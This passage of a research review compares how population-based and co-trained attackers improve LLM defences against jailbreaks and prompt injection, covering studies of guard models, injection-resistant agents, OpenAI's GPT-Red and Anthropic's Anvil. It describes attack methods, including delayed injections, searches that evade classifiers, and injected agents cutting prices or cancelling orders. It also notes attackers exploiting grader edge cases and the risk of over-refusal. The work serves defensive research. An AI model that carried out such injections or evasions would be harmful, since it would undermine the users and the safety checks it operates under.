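Every defender that trained on a learned attacker's prompts was nearly immune to that attacker, and most were much weaker against the others. Only the bottom row is low throughout. The learning attackers all had the same number of queries, so extra search doesn't explain the difference. (The paper's headline figure, a relative gain of more than 400 times, is less useful. On one of the four models, Active Attacks succeeded 31% of the time against the GFlowNet defender, while GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against the Active Attacks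 defender. The second number amounts to about two prompts in 3,000, so a handful more successes would have changed the ratio enormously.)

The two rows for public examples are the closest to a control with the same number of collected prompts, and the defenders in those rows did badly. However, the imitated prompts had worked only about 2% of the time against the untrained models, so fine-tuning on them mostly reinforced refusals that the models already gave. A set of successful human attacks might have performed far better.

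The ranking was also less clear in a second experiment, in which Yun and colleagues fine-tuned nine other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on the prompts found against the smallest model. On the three larger Qwen models, 20–28% of the test attacks succeeded after fine-tuning on the imitated public prompts, compared with 27–38% after fine-tuning on prompts from REINFORCE, the novelty bonus or the plain GFlowNet. Results varied by around ten percentage points between runs, so this order is uncertain, but prompts optimised against one small model are evidently not always better training data for another model. With prompts from Active Attacks, 2–3% of the test attacks succeeded on the same three models.

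None of the attackers in these tests searched against the finished defender, so the tests have no figure comparable to the 39% from Rainbow Teaming's second search. The near-zero figures in the bottom row may therefore understate the defender's vulnerability as much as the 0.3% did. Both this study and that of Lee and colleagues mainly use short, direct questions put to small models, rather than elaborate jailbreaks.

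A more specific worry is over-refusal, where the target learns to refuse harmless requests. The successful attacks that Yun and colleagues print include an ordinary medical question about treating tetanus and a request for advice on keeping other people off one's own network. The classifier had flagged both exchanges as unsafe, and the procedure trains the target to refuse prompts that the classifier flags. Yun and colleagues checked for side effects with six benchmarks of things like reasoning and general knowledge. Scores barely changed, but these benchmarks wouldn't show whether the target had started refusing medical questions.

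Other generated collections have also improved safety when used for training. *AutoRed* (2025) reports this for attacks written without a starting list of harmful instructions. But no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the same model fine-tuned on an evolved archive and on an equally large set of human-written attacks. Such a test could be fairly small, since Samvelyan and colleagues needed only 1,200 training prompts. A fair test would have to match the number of successful attacks as well as the number of prompts, use the same model to write the refusals, and run a new search for attacks against each fine-tuned model.

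## Controlled comparisons of population, single-adversary and fixed-set training

Three studies from September and October 2026 come closer to a fair test, because each trains several versions of a defender that differ in only a few respects. Pahwa and colleagues compare four attackers and four defenders with one of each. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, test what saved opponents add to co-training, and Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, compare an evolving supply of attacks with a fixed set. Each study's main result comes from a complete method with many parts, and the population accounts for only some of the improvement.

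### Four attackers against four defenders

In most of Pahwa and colleagues' experiments, the attackers write changes to a real web application. Each change has to build, pass the application's tests and complete a programming task. In 70% of cases it also has to hide a security flaw of an assigned type, which a program confirms by exploiting it, and in the rest it has to be harmless. The defenders review each change and state how confident they are in their verdict. An attacker's reward is higher when the four current defenders put less confidence in the correct verdict, and zero if its change fails any check. Since the exploit either works or doesn't, an attacker can't raise its reward by fooling a lenient judge.

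The attackers and defenders are all adapters on one 7-billion-parameter coding model, and all start with supervised fine-tuning on public examples of vulnerable code. The researchers trained them on one TypeScript application, then tested the defenders on four other applications in three other languages. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of flawed changes the defender flags and the share of harmless changes it passes, so guessing scores 50%.

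#### Scoring attackers against their peers

Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it earned more reward than expected and less likely if it earned less. The expected reward is called the *baseline*, and the actual reward minus the baseline is the *advantage*. An ordinary baseline is the average reward over a batch of different tasks. Some tasks are much easier than others, so a clumsy change on an easy task can have a positive advantage while a clever change on a hard task has a negative one.

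Pahwa and colleagues instead give the same task to m attackers, facing the same four defenders, and compare each attacker with the others. If Rᵢ is the reward of attacker i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (the average of the other m − 1 rewards)

In the worked example, the defenders have an average confidence of 68% in the correct verdict on one attacker's change and 32% on the other's. The attackers receive rewards of 0.32 and 0.68, so their advantages are −0.36 and +0.36. The task's difficulty affects both rewards, so it cancels out in the difference between them.

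How much noise this removes depends on how far the task itself determines the reward. Let σ² be the variance of the rewards and ρ the correlation between the rewards that two attackers earn on the same task. The average of the other m − 1 rewards has variance σ²[1 + (m − 2)ρ]/(m − 1), and its covariance with Rᵢ is ρσ². The variance of the advantage is therefore

σ² + σ²[1 + (m − 2)ρ]/(m − 1) − 2ρσ² = σ²(1 − ρ)m/(m − 1)

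An ordinary baseline is nearly constant, so the variance stays at σ². The peer baseline gives a lower variance only if ρ is greater than 1/m, which is 0.5 for the two attackers per task that the researchers used. They measured ρ = 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 0.67, so the margin is thin. At ρ = 0.60 the formula gives a variance of 0.80σ², and the measured variance was 0.77σ².

Lower noise doesn't guarantee a better defender. In one control, each adapter tried the same task twice and used its other attempt as the baseline. Two attempts by one adapter resemble each other more (ρ = 0.78), which reduced the variance to 0.44σ², but the defender's accuracy was 2.4 points lower than with the peer baseline. Pahwa and colleagues think this happened because each adapter practised on fewer tasks, with the same budget spent on 250 tasks twice instead of 500 tasks once.

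#### How much comes from the population

The researchers compared the versions on three problems. One was the unseen applications. In another, a 9-billion-parameter model searched whole code repositories for flaws described in 172 published security advisories. The third was jailbreaking, in which the attackers rewrite harmful requests and the defenders, 7-billion-parameter guard models, decide which prompts reach a frozen target, Qwen3.5-9B.

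| Training | Accuracy on unseen applications | Advisories recovered, of 172 | Jailbreak success with the guard in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 59.3% | 10 | 9.2% |
| Frozen attacker | 60.8% | – | – |
| One attacker and one defender | 61.4% | 14 | 8.2% |
| Four separate pairs, whose defenders vote | 62.2% | – | 6.4% |
| Population, own second attempt as baseline | 62.4% | – | 6.1% |
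| Population, ordinary baseline | 62.5% | 16 | 5.9% |
| Population, peer baseline (full method) | 64.8% | 18 | 4.6% |

The single-pair, population and full-method versions had equal training budgets, which in the main code experiment were 2,000 attacker-written changes per run. Supervised fine-tuning had no such budget because it is the starting point for all the other versions.

On unseen applications, the full method gains 5.5 points over supervised fine-tuning. Co-training a single pair accounts for 2.1 of those points, replacing the pair with a population adds 1.1, and the peer baseline adds 2.3. Of the 4.6-point reduction in jailbreaks, 1.0 comes from the single pair, 2.3 from the population and 1.3 from the peer baseline. Of the eight extra advisories, four come from the single pair, two from the population and two from the peer baseline.

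The population alone therefore accounts for about a fifth of the gain on unseen applications, half on jailbreaks and a quarter on the advisories. One could credit it with more, because a peer baseline can't be computed without a population. Pahwa and colleagues take a similar view, describing the population as a precondition for peer-relative credit rather than a separate source of gain.

The 1.1-point difference between the population and the single pair on unseen applications is also uncertain. Comparisons with the full method have standard errors of 0.4 to 0.6 points. If the standard error is similar here, the difference is only about two standard errors.

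Selection may also explain the effect, because the researchers deploy the defender with the best record from each population, while a single pair has only one defender. Separate training runs differ by a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If the four defenders in a population varied that much and the best one always had the best record, picking it would add about 1.5 points on average, which is more than the observed effect. The records come from matches during training, so they are probably a much weaker guide to accuracy on unseen applications, but the experiment doesn't separate selection from better training.

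The four separate pairs raise a similar question about jailbreaks. Their defenders were never trained against one another's attackers, but combining their votes reduced jailbreak success from 8.2% to 6.4%, most of the way to the population's 5.9%. The population still has a practical advantage because it requires running only one guard instead of four.

None of this seems to come from refusing more. On 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, refusal rates were 3.5% to 3.9% with the trained guards and 2.1% for the target without a guard. A second judge ranked the versions in the same order. The jailbreak rates look low partly because about half of the 1,725 test prompts were harmless. Among the harmful ones, 9.2% still succeeded against the full method, compared with 72% without a guard.

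#### Adaptation, variety and evolution

Another variant trained the defender against a frozen attacker, one that never learned. According to the study's protocol, each variant changes only the component under test, so this should be the only difference from the full method. The defender reached 60.8%, which is 4.0 points lower than the full method and slightly lower than a single pair in which both sides learned. On this evidence, having an opponent that adapts matters more than having several opponents. Pahwa and colleagues conclude that the gain from co-evolution "vanishes" against a frozen opponent, which is a little too strong, since 60.8% is still 1.5 points above supervised fine-tuning.

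Every 50 rounds, the tournament ranks the adapters by their match records plus a bonus for differing from the others, and replaces the weakest. Replacing it with a plain copy of a strong adapter, instead of a mutation or crossover, lowered accuracy only from 64.8% to 64.5%, which could easily be chance. Removing both the tournament and the bonus lowered accuracy to 63.6%. The attackers then used about three of six dimensions of concealment instead of more than five, and 5 of 12 training runs collapsed into trivial or repetitive behaviour, compared with 1 of 12 with both in place. So the benefit came from keeping the adapters different, and mutation and crossover contributed little.

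More varied training material helped at least as much as the population did. Adding one more application to the training set raised accuracy on unseen applications by 1.1 points, the same as the isolated effect of the population. Adding six applications and five more types of flaw raised this accuracy from 64.8% to 67.6%. A developer with a limited budget might do better to collect more training environments before adding more attackers.

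The jailbreak test used a fixed set of prompts, but a smaller experiment gives some idea of how the guards would hold up under adaptive attack. The final attackers' prompts succeeded 9.3% of the time against the final guard, 18.6% against a guard trained with a frozen attacker, and 31.5% against the co-trained guard from halfway through the run. The final guard had an advantage because it had trained against these attackers' predecessors. Older attackers succeeded against it 5.1% and 6.4% of the time, so it had kept its earlier defences even though the method doesn't train against historical opponents. The researchers didn't repeat this test with the single-pair guard or train a fresh attacker against each finished guard, so it is unknown how large the population's advantage is under adaptive attack.

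### What saved opponents add

Most co-training of language models for safety uses a single adversary. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. *MAGIC* trains a separate model for each role. According to Pahwa and colleagues, *MAGIC* reduced attack success from 36.5% to 2.3% when the attacker had one turn, but only from 94.9% to 85.4% when it had several. A defender can thus do well against the kind of attack it trained against and still be very weak against an attacker that can react to its answers.

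Zhang and colleagues train a defender against attackers that react to its behavior. The defender is an agent that carries out tasks such as shopping, banking and managing email, and the attacks are prompt injections. A task can contain several places for an injection. If the agent ignores the first one, the attacker sees what the agent did instead and can adapt the next one. An agent may complete a purchase for the user and also leak a passcode to the attacker, so programs check separately whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent completed the user's task. The defender's reward is 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for staying safe without completing it, and −1 if the attack succeeds.

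Attacker and defender both start from Qwen3.5-9B, and the attacker first learns from successful attacks written by stronger models. Co-training then uses a mixture of opponents. In 40% of the practice runs that include an attack, the current attacker faces the current defender. In 25%, the current defender faces a saved attacker, in another 25% the current attacker faces a saved defender, and in the remaining 10% the defender faces one of a few fixed templates. Each side has up to four saved opponents in use at a time, with a preference for those that have earned high rewards. The population consists only of past opponents, without mutation or crossover.

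The researchers tested each finished defender on 168 fixed-template attacks and 1,187 adaptive ones. One trained attacker, frozen for the test, generated all the adaptive attacks.

| Defender | Success of fixed templates | Success of adaptive attacks | Tasks completed safely under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Trained on fixed templates | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
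| Co-trained with the current opponent | 4.6% | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Co-trained with current and saved opponents | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, then fine-tuned on demonstrations | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Training on fixed templates cut the success of those templates by 62% but the success of adaptive attacks by only 25%. A developer who tested only with the templates would see hardly any difference between this defender and the two co-trained ones. The ranking is clearer under adaptive attack, where co-training lowered the success rate by 2.9 points and saved opponents lowered it by a further 2.4.

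These differences are less certain than the study's error ranges suggest. Zhang and colleagues trained each defender once and repeated only the evaluation over three seeds, so the spread across seeds, at most about one point for these attack rates, measures only variation in the test. A second training run might change the results by more than the 2.4-point difference. The defenders also trained for different lengths of time, with checkpoints taken at step 240 for the fixed templates, 550 for co-training without saved opponents and 430 for co-training with them.

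#### Which side needs the history

The usual argument for saved opponents is that they stop a defender from forgetting old attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving saved opponents to the defender, the attacker, or both. Out of 1,187 adaptive attacks, 338 succeeded against the defender trained without saved opponents. That number fell to 332 when the defender practised against saved attackers, 327 when the attacker practised against saved defenders, and 313 when both did.

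The first of these one-sided designs resembles ARLAS, a method from *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025), which trains a web agent against current and earlier attackers. A reduction of six successful attacks out of 1,187 is too small to count as evidence that this kind of history helps. The attackers' success rates against the untrained model are more suggestive. The rate was 57.4% when neither side trained against saved opponents, 58.2% when only the defender did, 63.1% when only the attacker did, and 65.7% when both did. Practice against varied defenders seems to have made the attacker stronger, which gave the defender harder training. Forgetting may not have been much of a problem in a run of this length.

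The four versions had the same overall share of historical matches, but each side's experience still differed between versions. For example, when only the defender plays against saved opponents, the attacker gets less practice, because saved attackers take its place in those matches and don't learn from them. Each version was again trained only once.

#### The 2 by 2 test of starting point and data

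The largest drop in the table by far, from 25.8% to 0.2%, comes after co-training. Two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, do training tasks while the saved attackers try to divert them. The researchers keep the runs in which the stronger model resisted the attack and completed the task, add some successful runs in which no attack was triggered, and fine-tune the defender to imitate the resulting 5,760 runs.

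Imitating better models might have produced that improvement without any co-evolution. To test this, Zhang and colleagues independently varied the defender's starting model (untrained or co-trained) and the attacks used in the runs that supplied its demonstrations (fixed attacks or the saved attackers). All four versions used the same source tasks, the same division of work between the two stronger models and the same number of updates. The table shows how often adaptive attacks succeeded, with counts out of 1,187.

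| Starting point | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under saved attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 15.0% (178) | 6.0% (71) |
| Co-trained defender | 9.0% (107) | 0.25% (3) |

Fine-tuning the untrained model on demonstrations under fixed attacks reduced attack success from about 41% to 15%. This version, trained without co-evolution, did much better than the co-trained defender did before fine-tuning. Co-evolution accounts for most of the remaining 15 points. Fine-tuning on demonstrations collected under saved attackers prevented another 107 successful attacks from the first starting point and 104 from the second, so the two benefits are almost exactly additive. The fully trained version also completed 75.4% of tasks safely, compared with 59.0% for the version without co-evolution.

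This is good evidence that attackers from co-training are useful for collecting demonstrations. It is weaker evidence that a population of attackers helps, because no version used demonstrations collected under only the latest attacker. One strong adaptive attacker might have done as well as several saved ones. Similarly, the better starting point came from using both co-training and saved opponents, and the test doesn't separate their effects.

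#### Results with other attackers

The attacker in the main test came from the same co-training run that supplied attackers for the demonstrations, so the final defender had learned from examples of how to handle closely related attacks. Zhang and colleagues also ran AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks on agents, with GPT-5.4 as the attacker. If its first injection failed, GPT-5.4 could rewrite the injection once. The attack goals had not appeared in training, although some of the simulated tools had.

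| Attacker | Untrained | Co-trained | Co-trained and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the co-training run | 41.3% | 25.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 on AgentLAB | 37.4% | 15.8% | 14.1% |

With GPT-5.4 as the attacker, nearly all the protection came from co-training, and fine-tuning on demonstrations reduced successful attacks only from 150 to 134 out of 949. The demonstrations also helped the agent finish its work, raising safe completions from 70.4% to 77.1%. On the harder version of InjecAgent, a benchmark with fixed injections, they cut the attack success rate from 17.4% to 2.0%. The near-perfect score that demonstrations achieved in the main test thus depends heavily on the attacker. The AgentLAB test did not include the versions trained on fixed templates or without saved opponents, so it can't show whether training against saved opponents improves resistance to an unfamiliar attacker.

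More attempts from familiar attackers had a smaller effect. Four saved attackers with two tries each succeeded on 5.0% of the cases against the final defender, up from 0.25% on the first try. They succeeded on 23.0% against the version without co-evolution. The researchers also resumed training one attacker against the frozen final defender, but its success rate never rose above 0.6%. That attacker may have had too few early successes to learn from, like the disengaged populations in older co-evolution experiments.

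### A fixed attack set against an evolving search

Yang and colleagues also defend agents against prompt injection, but they focus on attacks that take effect late. These injections look like part of the user's task and divert the agent only after it has worked normally for several steps, whereas ordinary test injections instruct it to do something suspicious immediately.

They first rewrote 48 attacks from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, in this style. The rewrites kept the attacker's goal, the position of the injection and the tool the attacker wanted the agent to misuse. The number of successful attacks rose from 3 to 10 against Meta-SecAlign, a model fine-tuned to ignore injections, from 4 to 26 against one filter, and from 7 to 16 against another. Defences trained on a fixed collection of attacks had apparently relied a good deal on how the attacks looked.

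Their own method searches for new attacks in every round of training. For each user task it keeps a tree with three levels, which are the step at which the injection appears, the general method and the exact text. The search works down the tree, choosing at each level the branch v with the highest value of

(Sᵥ/Nᵥ) × Lᵥ + C√(ln N/Nᵥ)

Nᵥ is the number of attacks tried through branch v, Sᵥ the number that succeeded, Lᵥ their average delay on a scale from 0 to 1, and N the number of attacks tried through the branch above it. The first term favours attacks that work and take effect late. The second term, weighted by the constant C, favours branches that the search has rarely tried. In each round, a language model writes 15 new attacks per task, and the defender then trains on the results. The defender's reward covers safety, progress on the user's task and correct formatting.

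The trees carry over from one round to the next, so they mix results against old and new defenders. A branch that succeeded in nine of its first ten attempts still has a recorded success rate of 45% after ten straight failures against a better defender. The search can waste many attempts on that branch before moving on.

#### How quickly the fixed set runs out

In one version of the training, Yang and colleagues replaced the search with AgentDojo's original attacks. The success rate of those attacks fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and gradually declined to zero over the remaining six. When the search kept supplying new attacks, their success rate fell more slowly, from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. With the defender frozen, the search's success rate rose steadily from 27.3% to 66.2%. It reached only 51.0% when the researchers stopped rewarding delay.

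These curves show that the fixed set ran out and that the search could find better attacks. They don't show which defender is stronger, because each defender faced different attacks. For that, the researchers tested both on held-out AgentDojo tasks:

| Defender | Attack success | Tasks completed safely under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36.4% | 43.2% | 63.2% |
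| Supervised fine-tuning only | 14.4% | 41.9% | 45.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with the fixed set | 9.7% | 76.2% | 70.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with the search | 4.2% | 83.1% | 77.9% |

Training on the fixed set accounted for 26.7 of the 32.2-point reduction in attack success. The search more than halved the attack success that remained. This was on AgentDojo's own attacks, where the fixed-set defender should have had an advantage. The defender trained with the search also completed more tasks, both with and without attacks, so its lower attack success was not simply due to over-refusal.

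The comparison provides little evidence about how many attackers a developer needs, because it compared a search that kept a population of attacks with a fixed set and included no version with a single learning attacker. The search also supplied new attacks every round, and Yang and colleagues don't report a control with an equally large number of attacks written in advance, so some of the 5.5-point difference could come from having more training material.

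#### Generalisation to unseen attacks

The defender trained with the search was then tested on two suites of attacks that adapt to the defence under test. Attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time on AutoDojo and 12.4% on ASPI, two to three times the defender's rate on the ordinary AgentDojo test. For Meta-SecAlign, the best of the three outside defences in this comparison, the rates were 18.9% and 17.5%. Yang and colleagues had retrained Meta-SecAlign on the same data split, so it is a reasonable stand-in for training without an evolving attacker, but its training method differs in many other ways.

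Their fixed-set defender would have been a much better comparison, but they did not run it on either suite. They argue that continued pressure from new attacks makes their main defender generalise. The fixed-set defender's 9.7% attack success rate on the ordinary test is consistent with that, but nobody knows how far the rate would have risen under adaptive attack.

The search-trained defender again did better than the outside defences on 132 late-acting attacks that it had not trained on. But the same search procedure had found those attacks during the run with the frozen defender. They are therefore similar to the attacks the search-trained defender had trained on, which makes them a weaker test than the two outside suites.

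### The isolated effects together

In all three studies, changes to the learning algorithm had effects about as large as changes to the opponents. On Pahwa and colleagues' unseen applications, the peer baseline added twice as much as the population. Zhang and colleagues trained on the same fixed templates with two algorithms, and adaptive attacks then succeeded 31.0% of the time with PPO and 39.8% with GRPO. That gap is larger than the combined effect of co-training and saved opponents, though GRPO was slower and its checkpoint came from much earlier in training. Yang and colleagues' algorithm standardises each part of the reward separately. Replacing it with GRPO raised attack success from 4.2% to 11.0%, while replacing the search with a fixed set raised it only to 9.7%. A population method may therefore outperform a method from another paper because of its learning algorithm, so only comparisons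 within a study provide much evidence about the effect of populations.

The table lists those comparisons. The first six rows cover populations or parts of them, and the last three cover comparisons in which attacks from co-training or a search replace fixed attacks.

| Study | Change to the training | Result before and after | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pahwa and colleagues | One pair to a population, ordinary baseline | Accuracy on unseen applications: 61.4% to 62.5% | Perhaps two standard errors; the population can deploy its best defender |
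| Pahwa and colleagues | The same, for jailbreaks | Attack success: 8.2% to 5.9% | Four separate guards that vote reach 6.4%; fixed test prompts |
| Pahwa and colleagues | Tournament and bonus for variety added | Accuracy on unseen applications: 63.6% to 64.8% | Two changes at once |
| Pahwa and colleagues | Copying replaced by mutation and crossover | Accuracy on unseen applications: 64.5% to 64.8% | Could easily be chance |
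| Zhang and colleagues | Saved opponents added for both sides | Attack success: 28.1% to 25.8% | One training run each, of different lengths |
| Zhang and colleagues | Saved attackers added for the defender only | Attack success: 28.5% to 28.0% | A difference of six attacks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Demonstrations under saved attackers instead of fixed attacks, untrained start | Attack success: 15.0% to 6.0% | No comparison with a single adaptive attacker |
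| Zhang and colleagues | The same, co-trained start | Attack success: 9.0% to 0.25% | The test attacker came from the same training run |
| Yang and colleagues | Evolving search instead of a fixed set | Attack success: 9.7% to 4.2% | More training attacks; no single learning attacker for comparison |

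## What AI companies report from their own training and testing

The controlled comparisons used fairly small models. AI companies have results from the much stronger models they sell, but they rarely publish comparisons with the same model trained by a different method, so it is hard to tell how much any one part of the training contributed.

Meta was an early user of evolved attacks. Its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models lists Rainbow Teaming among several techniques for generating adversarial prompts to supplement safety data that came mainly from people. The report doesn't separate the effect of those prompts from that of the other data, so it shows only that a large company found the method practical. Google reported in 2025 that it had fine-tuned Gemini on prompt injections produced by automated attacks. *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's paper on its own attacker, counts Google's work among earlier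 efforts that either relied on prompting the attacker or trained it on narrow goals in few settings.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection. OpenAI trained it by self-play, meaning that it learned by competing against models that were learning too. The population is on the defenders' side, with one attacker facing a varied collection of defenders. Each round of training has four steps:

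1. The algorithm draws a task, such as answering a question from the user's email, and one of the defenders. It also picks a place for the injection and a goal, such as sending private data to an outside address.
2. The attacker drafts injections and tries them on that defender. It sees the response and often the defender's token probabilities as well. When it is satisfied or out of time, it submits one final attack.
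3. Programs and language models check that the attack stays within the rules. It may change only a single tool result or a few unprivileged files, for instance, because a real attacker couldn't edit the whole conversation.
4. The defender resumes its task with the injection in place. Both sides receive rewards, and reinforcement learning updates both.

The attacker earns a reward only if its final attack is valid and achieves the goal. The defender earns a reward by ignoring the injection and completing the user's original task. These rewards aren't exact opposites, because neither side earns one if the defender ignores the injection but fails the task.

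OpenAI also trained on "direct" injections, in which the attacker uses a chat message to try to override higher-priority instructions, such as the developer's. A program checks whether the attacker or the defender won, and the rewards are often symmetric. For jailbreaks, a rubric measures how close the answer comes to a maximally harmful one. The attacker tries to raise that score and the defender tries to lower it.

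GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and its opponents included past OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5. Its training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model in the GPT-5 series. According to *GPT-Red*, this was the largest documented safety training run, though the paper gives no absolute compute figure.

### What the variety of defenders contributed

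In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, like the attacker that Perez and colleagues trained four years earlier. OpenAI addressed this by adding defenders, especially ones that were robust to different kinds of attack. If no single attack beats all of them, the attacker has to look for each defender's weakness.

The researchers trained an early version of the attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks found for each one against the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, and the researchers conclude that the attacker had found varied strategies suited to different models. That is plausible, but an attack can also fail to transfer because the attacker tuned its wording to one model, even if the underlying trick is the same. The researchers don't report the same measurement for attackers trained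 against one, three or five defenders, so it is unclear how many defenders are enough.

A separate experiment measured the effect on the defender. Here the attacker started from an internal model without safety training and the defender from a smaller GPT-5 model. The researchers compared three sources of attacks:

- a frozen attacker that wrote its attacks without testing them
- a frozen attacker that could test drafts on the defender
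- an attacker that learned by self-play

The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and was the most robust on held-out tests. This agrees with Pahwa and colleagues' finding that an opponent's ability to adapt matters a great deal. But the experiment varied the attacker, not the number of defenders, so it is stronger evidence for co-training than for using a population.

Training the defender seems to help the attacker as well. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, the attacker did well against the defender it had practised on but worse against others, and was more likely to collapse onto one strategy. In self-play, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved version of the defender, with little sign of the forgetting that was a problem in older co-evolution experiments.

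In another comparison, with equal numbers of queries to the defender, a frozen attacker succeeded more often when it revised its drafts in response to the results than when it made independent attempts, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew. The varied defenders, the training and the chance to revise therefore all contribute to GPT-Red's strength, and OpenAI changed all three while developing the final system.

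### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, the model it wanted to protect, on GPT-Red's attacks as part of the model's ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers measured how often each attack worked, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also kept one dataset from each kind of task out of training, along with all agentic coding tasks, in which the model works on software with elevated access to tools.

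| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | GPT-Red | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89%, depending on the set |
| Scenarios from a public contest, attacked afresh | GPT-Red, searching against GPT-5.6 | Under 4% of attacks succeeded |
| The contest's original attacks | People | None succeeded, after correcting one grading error |
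| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | A specialised trained attacker | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The first row looks the worst partly because the researchers selected the strongest attacks for it. They also warn that labelling errors and ambiguous tasks sometimes make a perfect score impossible. The third row looks the best, but people wrote those attacks before GPT-5.6 existed, so the test has the usual weakness of a fixed set.

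The second row comes closest to an adaptive evaluation, because GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks against the finished model. Its figure is an average over attempts, and ten independent attempts would raise it to about a third. The test left out the protections that OpenAI places around the model, so real attackers should find the product harder to break than the model tested here.

GPT-5.6 had also trained on attacks from the attacker used in that row. Yun and colleagues found that a defender can resist a familiar attacker and still be weak against others. OpenAI's held-out scenarios test whether the defence carries over to new tasks, not to new attackers. The direct-injection tests have a similar limit, because five of the six sets came from OpenAI's own attackers. The only outside set, Tensor Trust, came from an online game in which people attack each other's prompts.

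The comparison with GPT-5.1 can't isolate GPT-Red's effect. GPT-5.1 is a reasonable baseline because OpenAI had trained every production model since GPT-5.2 on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. But the two models are several releases apart, and any other changes OpenAI made in between also contribute to the difference. To measure the effect of the population, OpenAI would have to train copies of one model on the same number of attacks from three different attackers: one that had practised against many defenders, one that had practised against a single defender, and one that was frozen. It could do this with a much smaller model than GPT-5.6. The paper also lists over-refusal among OpenAI's measurements but reports no results for it.

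Some of the attackers' successes were grading errors. In one case, the instructions banned symbols and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grading program counted as a violation. The researchers say their attackers often exploited such edge cases. One of the direct-injection test sets consists of these attacks, so GPT-5.6 may score better on that set partly because it learned how the graders read ambiguous instructions.

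GPT-Red had less training on multi-turn attacks, attacks hidden in images and jailbreaks. *GPT-Red* gives no success rates that would show how much this matters. It could matter a lot, since *MAGIC* protected its defender well against single-turn attacks but only slightly against multi-turn ones. GPT-5.6's results on single injections are therefore weak evidence of how well it would resist a hostile user in a long conversation.

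### GPT-Red against human attackers

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public 2025 prompt injection contest. The researchers replaced each human-written attack with one that GPT-Red wrote for the same place and goal, then ran the new attack against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than the human contestants.

The test also included an ordinary GPT-5.5 with no special training as an attacker. It roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and did much better than they had once it could try drafts on the defender. A good part of the machine's lead over people therefore came from being able to query the defender many times. GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 even at the same number of queries, so its training helped as well.

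The human contestants had already finished their attacks when OpenAI ran its test, and the comparison with GPT-Red doesn't control for the hours, queries or feedback each side received. The researchers caution that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

In two further tests, neither of which included human attackers, GPT-Red attacked systems it had not trained against. The first was a vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent that takes orders and sets prices over Slack. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The second was a coding agent, attacked in ten data-theft tasks with three runs for each attacker. GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 progressed equally well on the easy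 tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

### Anthropic's Anvil

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. In October it said it had met the goal. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a test on eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of classifiers, the filters that guard its production models. The automated system found a better jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and an equally good one in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

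The company described the system, called Anvil, in a technical post in November. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on that post, gives the same 23 out of 24 and adds two other comparisons with people.

| | Human testers | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons questions | In one bounty, a serious jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three, in 430 hours over more than seven weeks | Better than the best human result in 23 of 24 combinations, in 24–48 hours |
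| Cyberattack tasks | 11 of the 22 combinations of task and model they tried, or 2 by Anthropic's stricter rule | All 24 combinations, with first successes after 0.5–3.5 hours |
| Extracting a model's hidden reasoning | First substantial leak after about 102,200 requests | First substantial leak after 435 requests |

#### A search without a population

Anvil starts many separate Claude sessions, which attack the target in parallel, and each session adjusts its requests according to the replies. Researchers can suggest opening strategies, such as spreading a request over several turns or asking in a foreign language. 智东西 mentions no archive, crossover or selection between sessions, so Anvil doesn't appear to keep an evolved population.

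Within a session, though, Anvil does something close to mutation and selection with a population of one. In more than 84% of sessions, it made at least five attempts in a row to find a version of a request that the classifier would let through before moving on to the next part of the task. Most of the intelligence is in the model that rewrites the requests, and stronger Claude models generally made Anvil more successful.

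Anthropic also compared Anvil with the company's previous best automated attacker. On similar budgets, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cyberattack tasks and the older system completed 75. The older system could already back up and retry a conversation, but it lacked tools for probing the classifier's scores and exploring complex strategies. This is one of the better-matched comparisons from any company, but neither system used a population of attacks. It would have been interesting to also test an evolutionary search with the same model, tools and budget.

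#### Whether the human comparisons were fair

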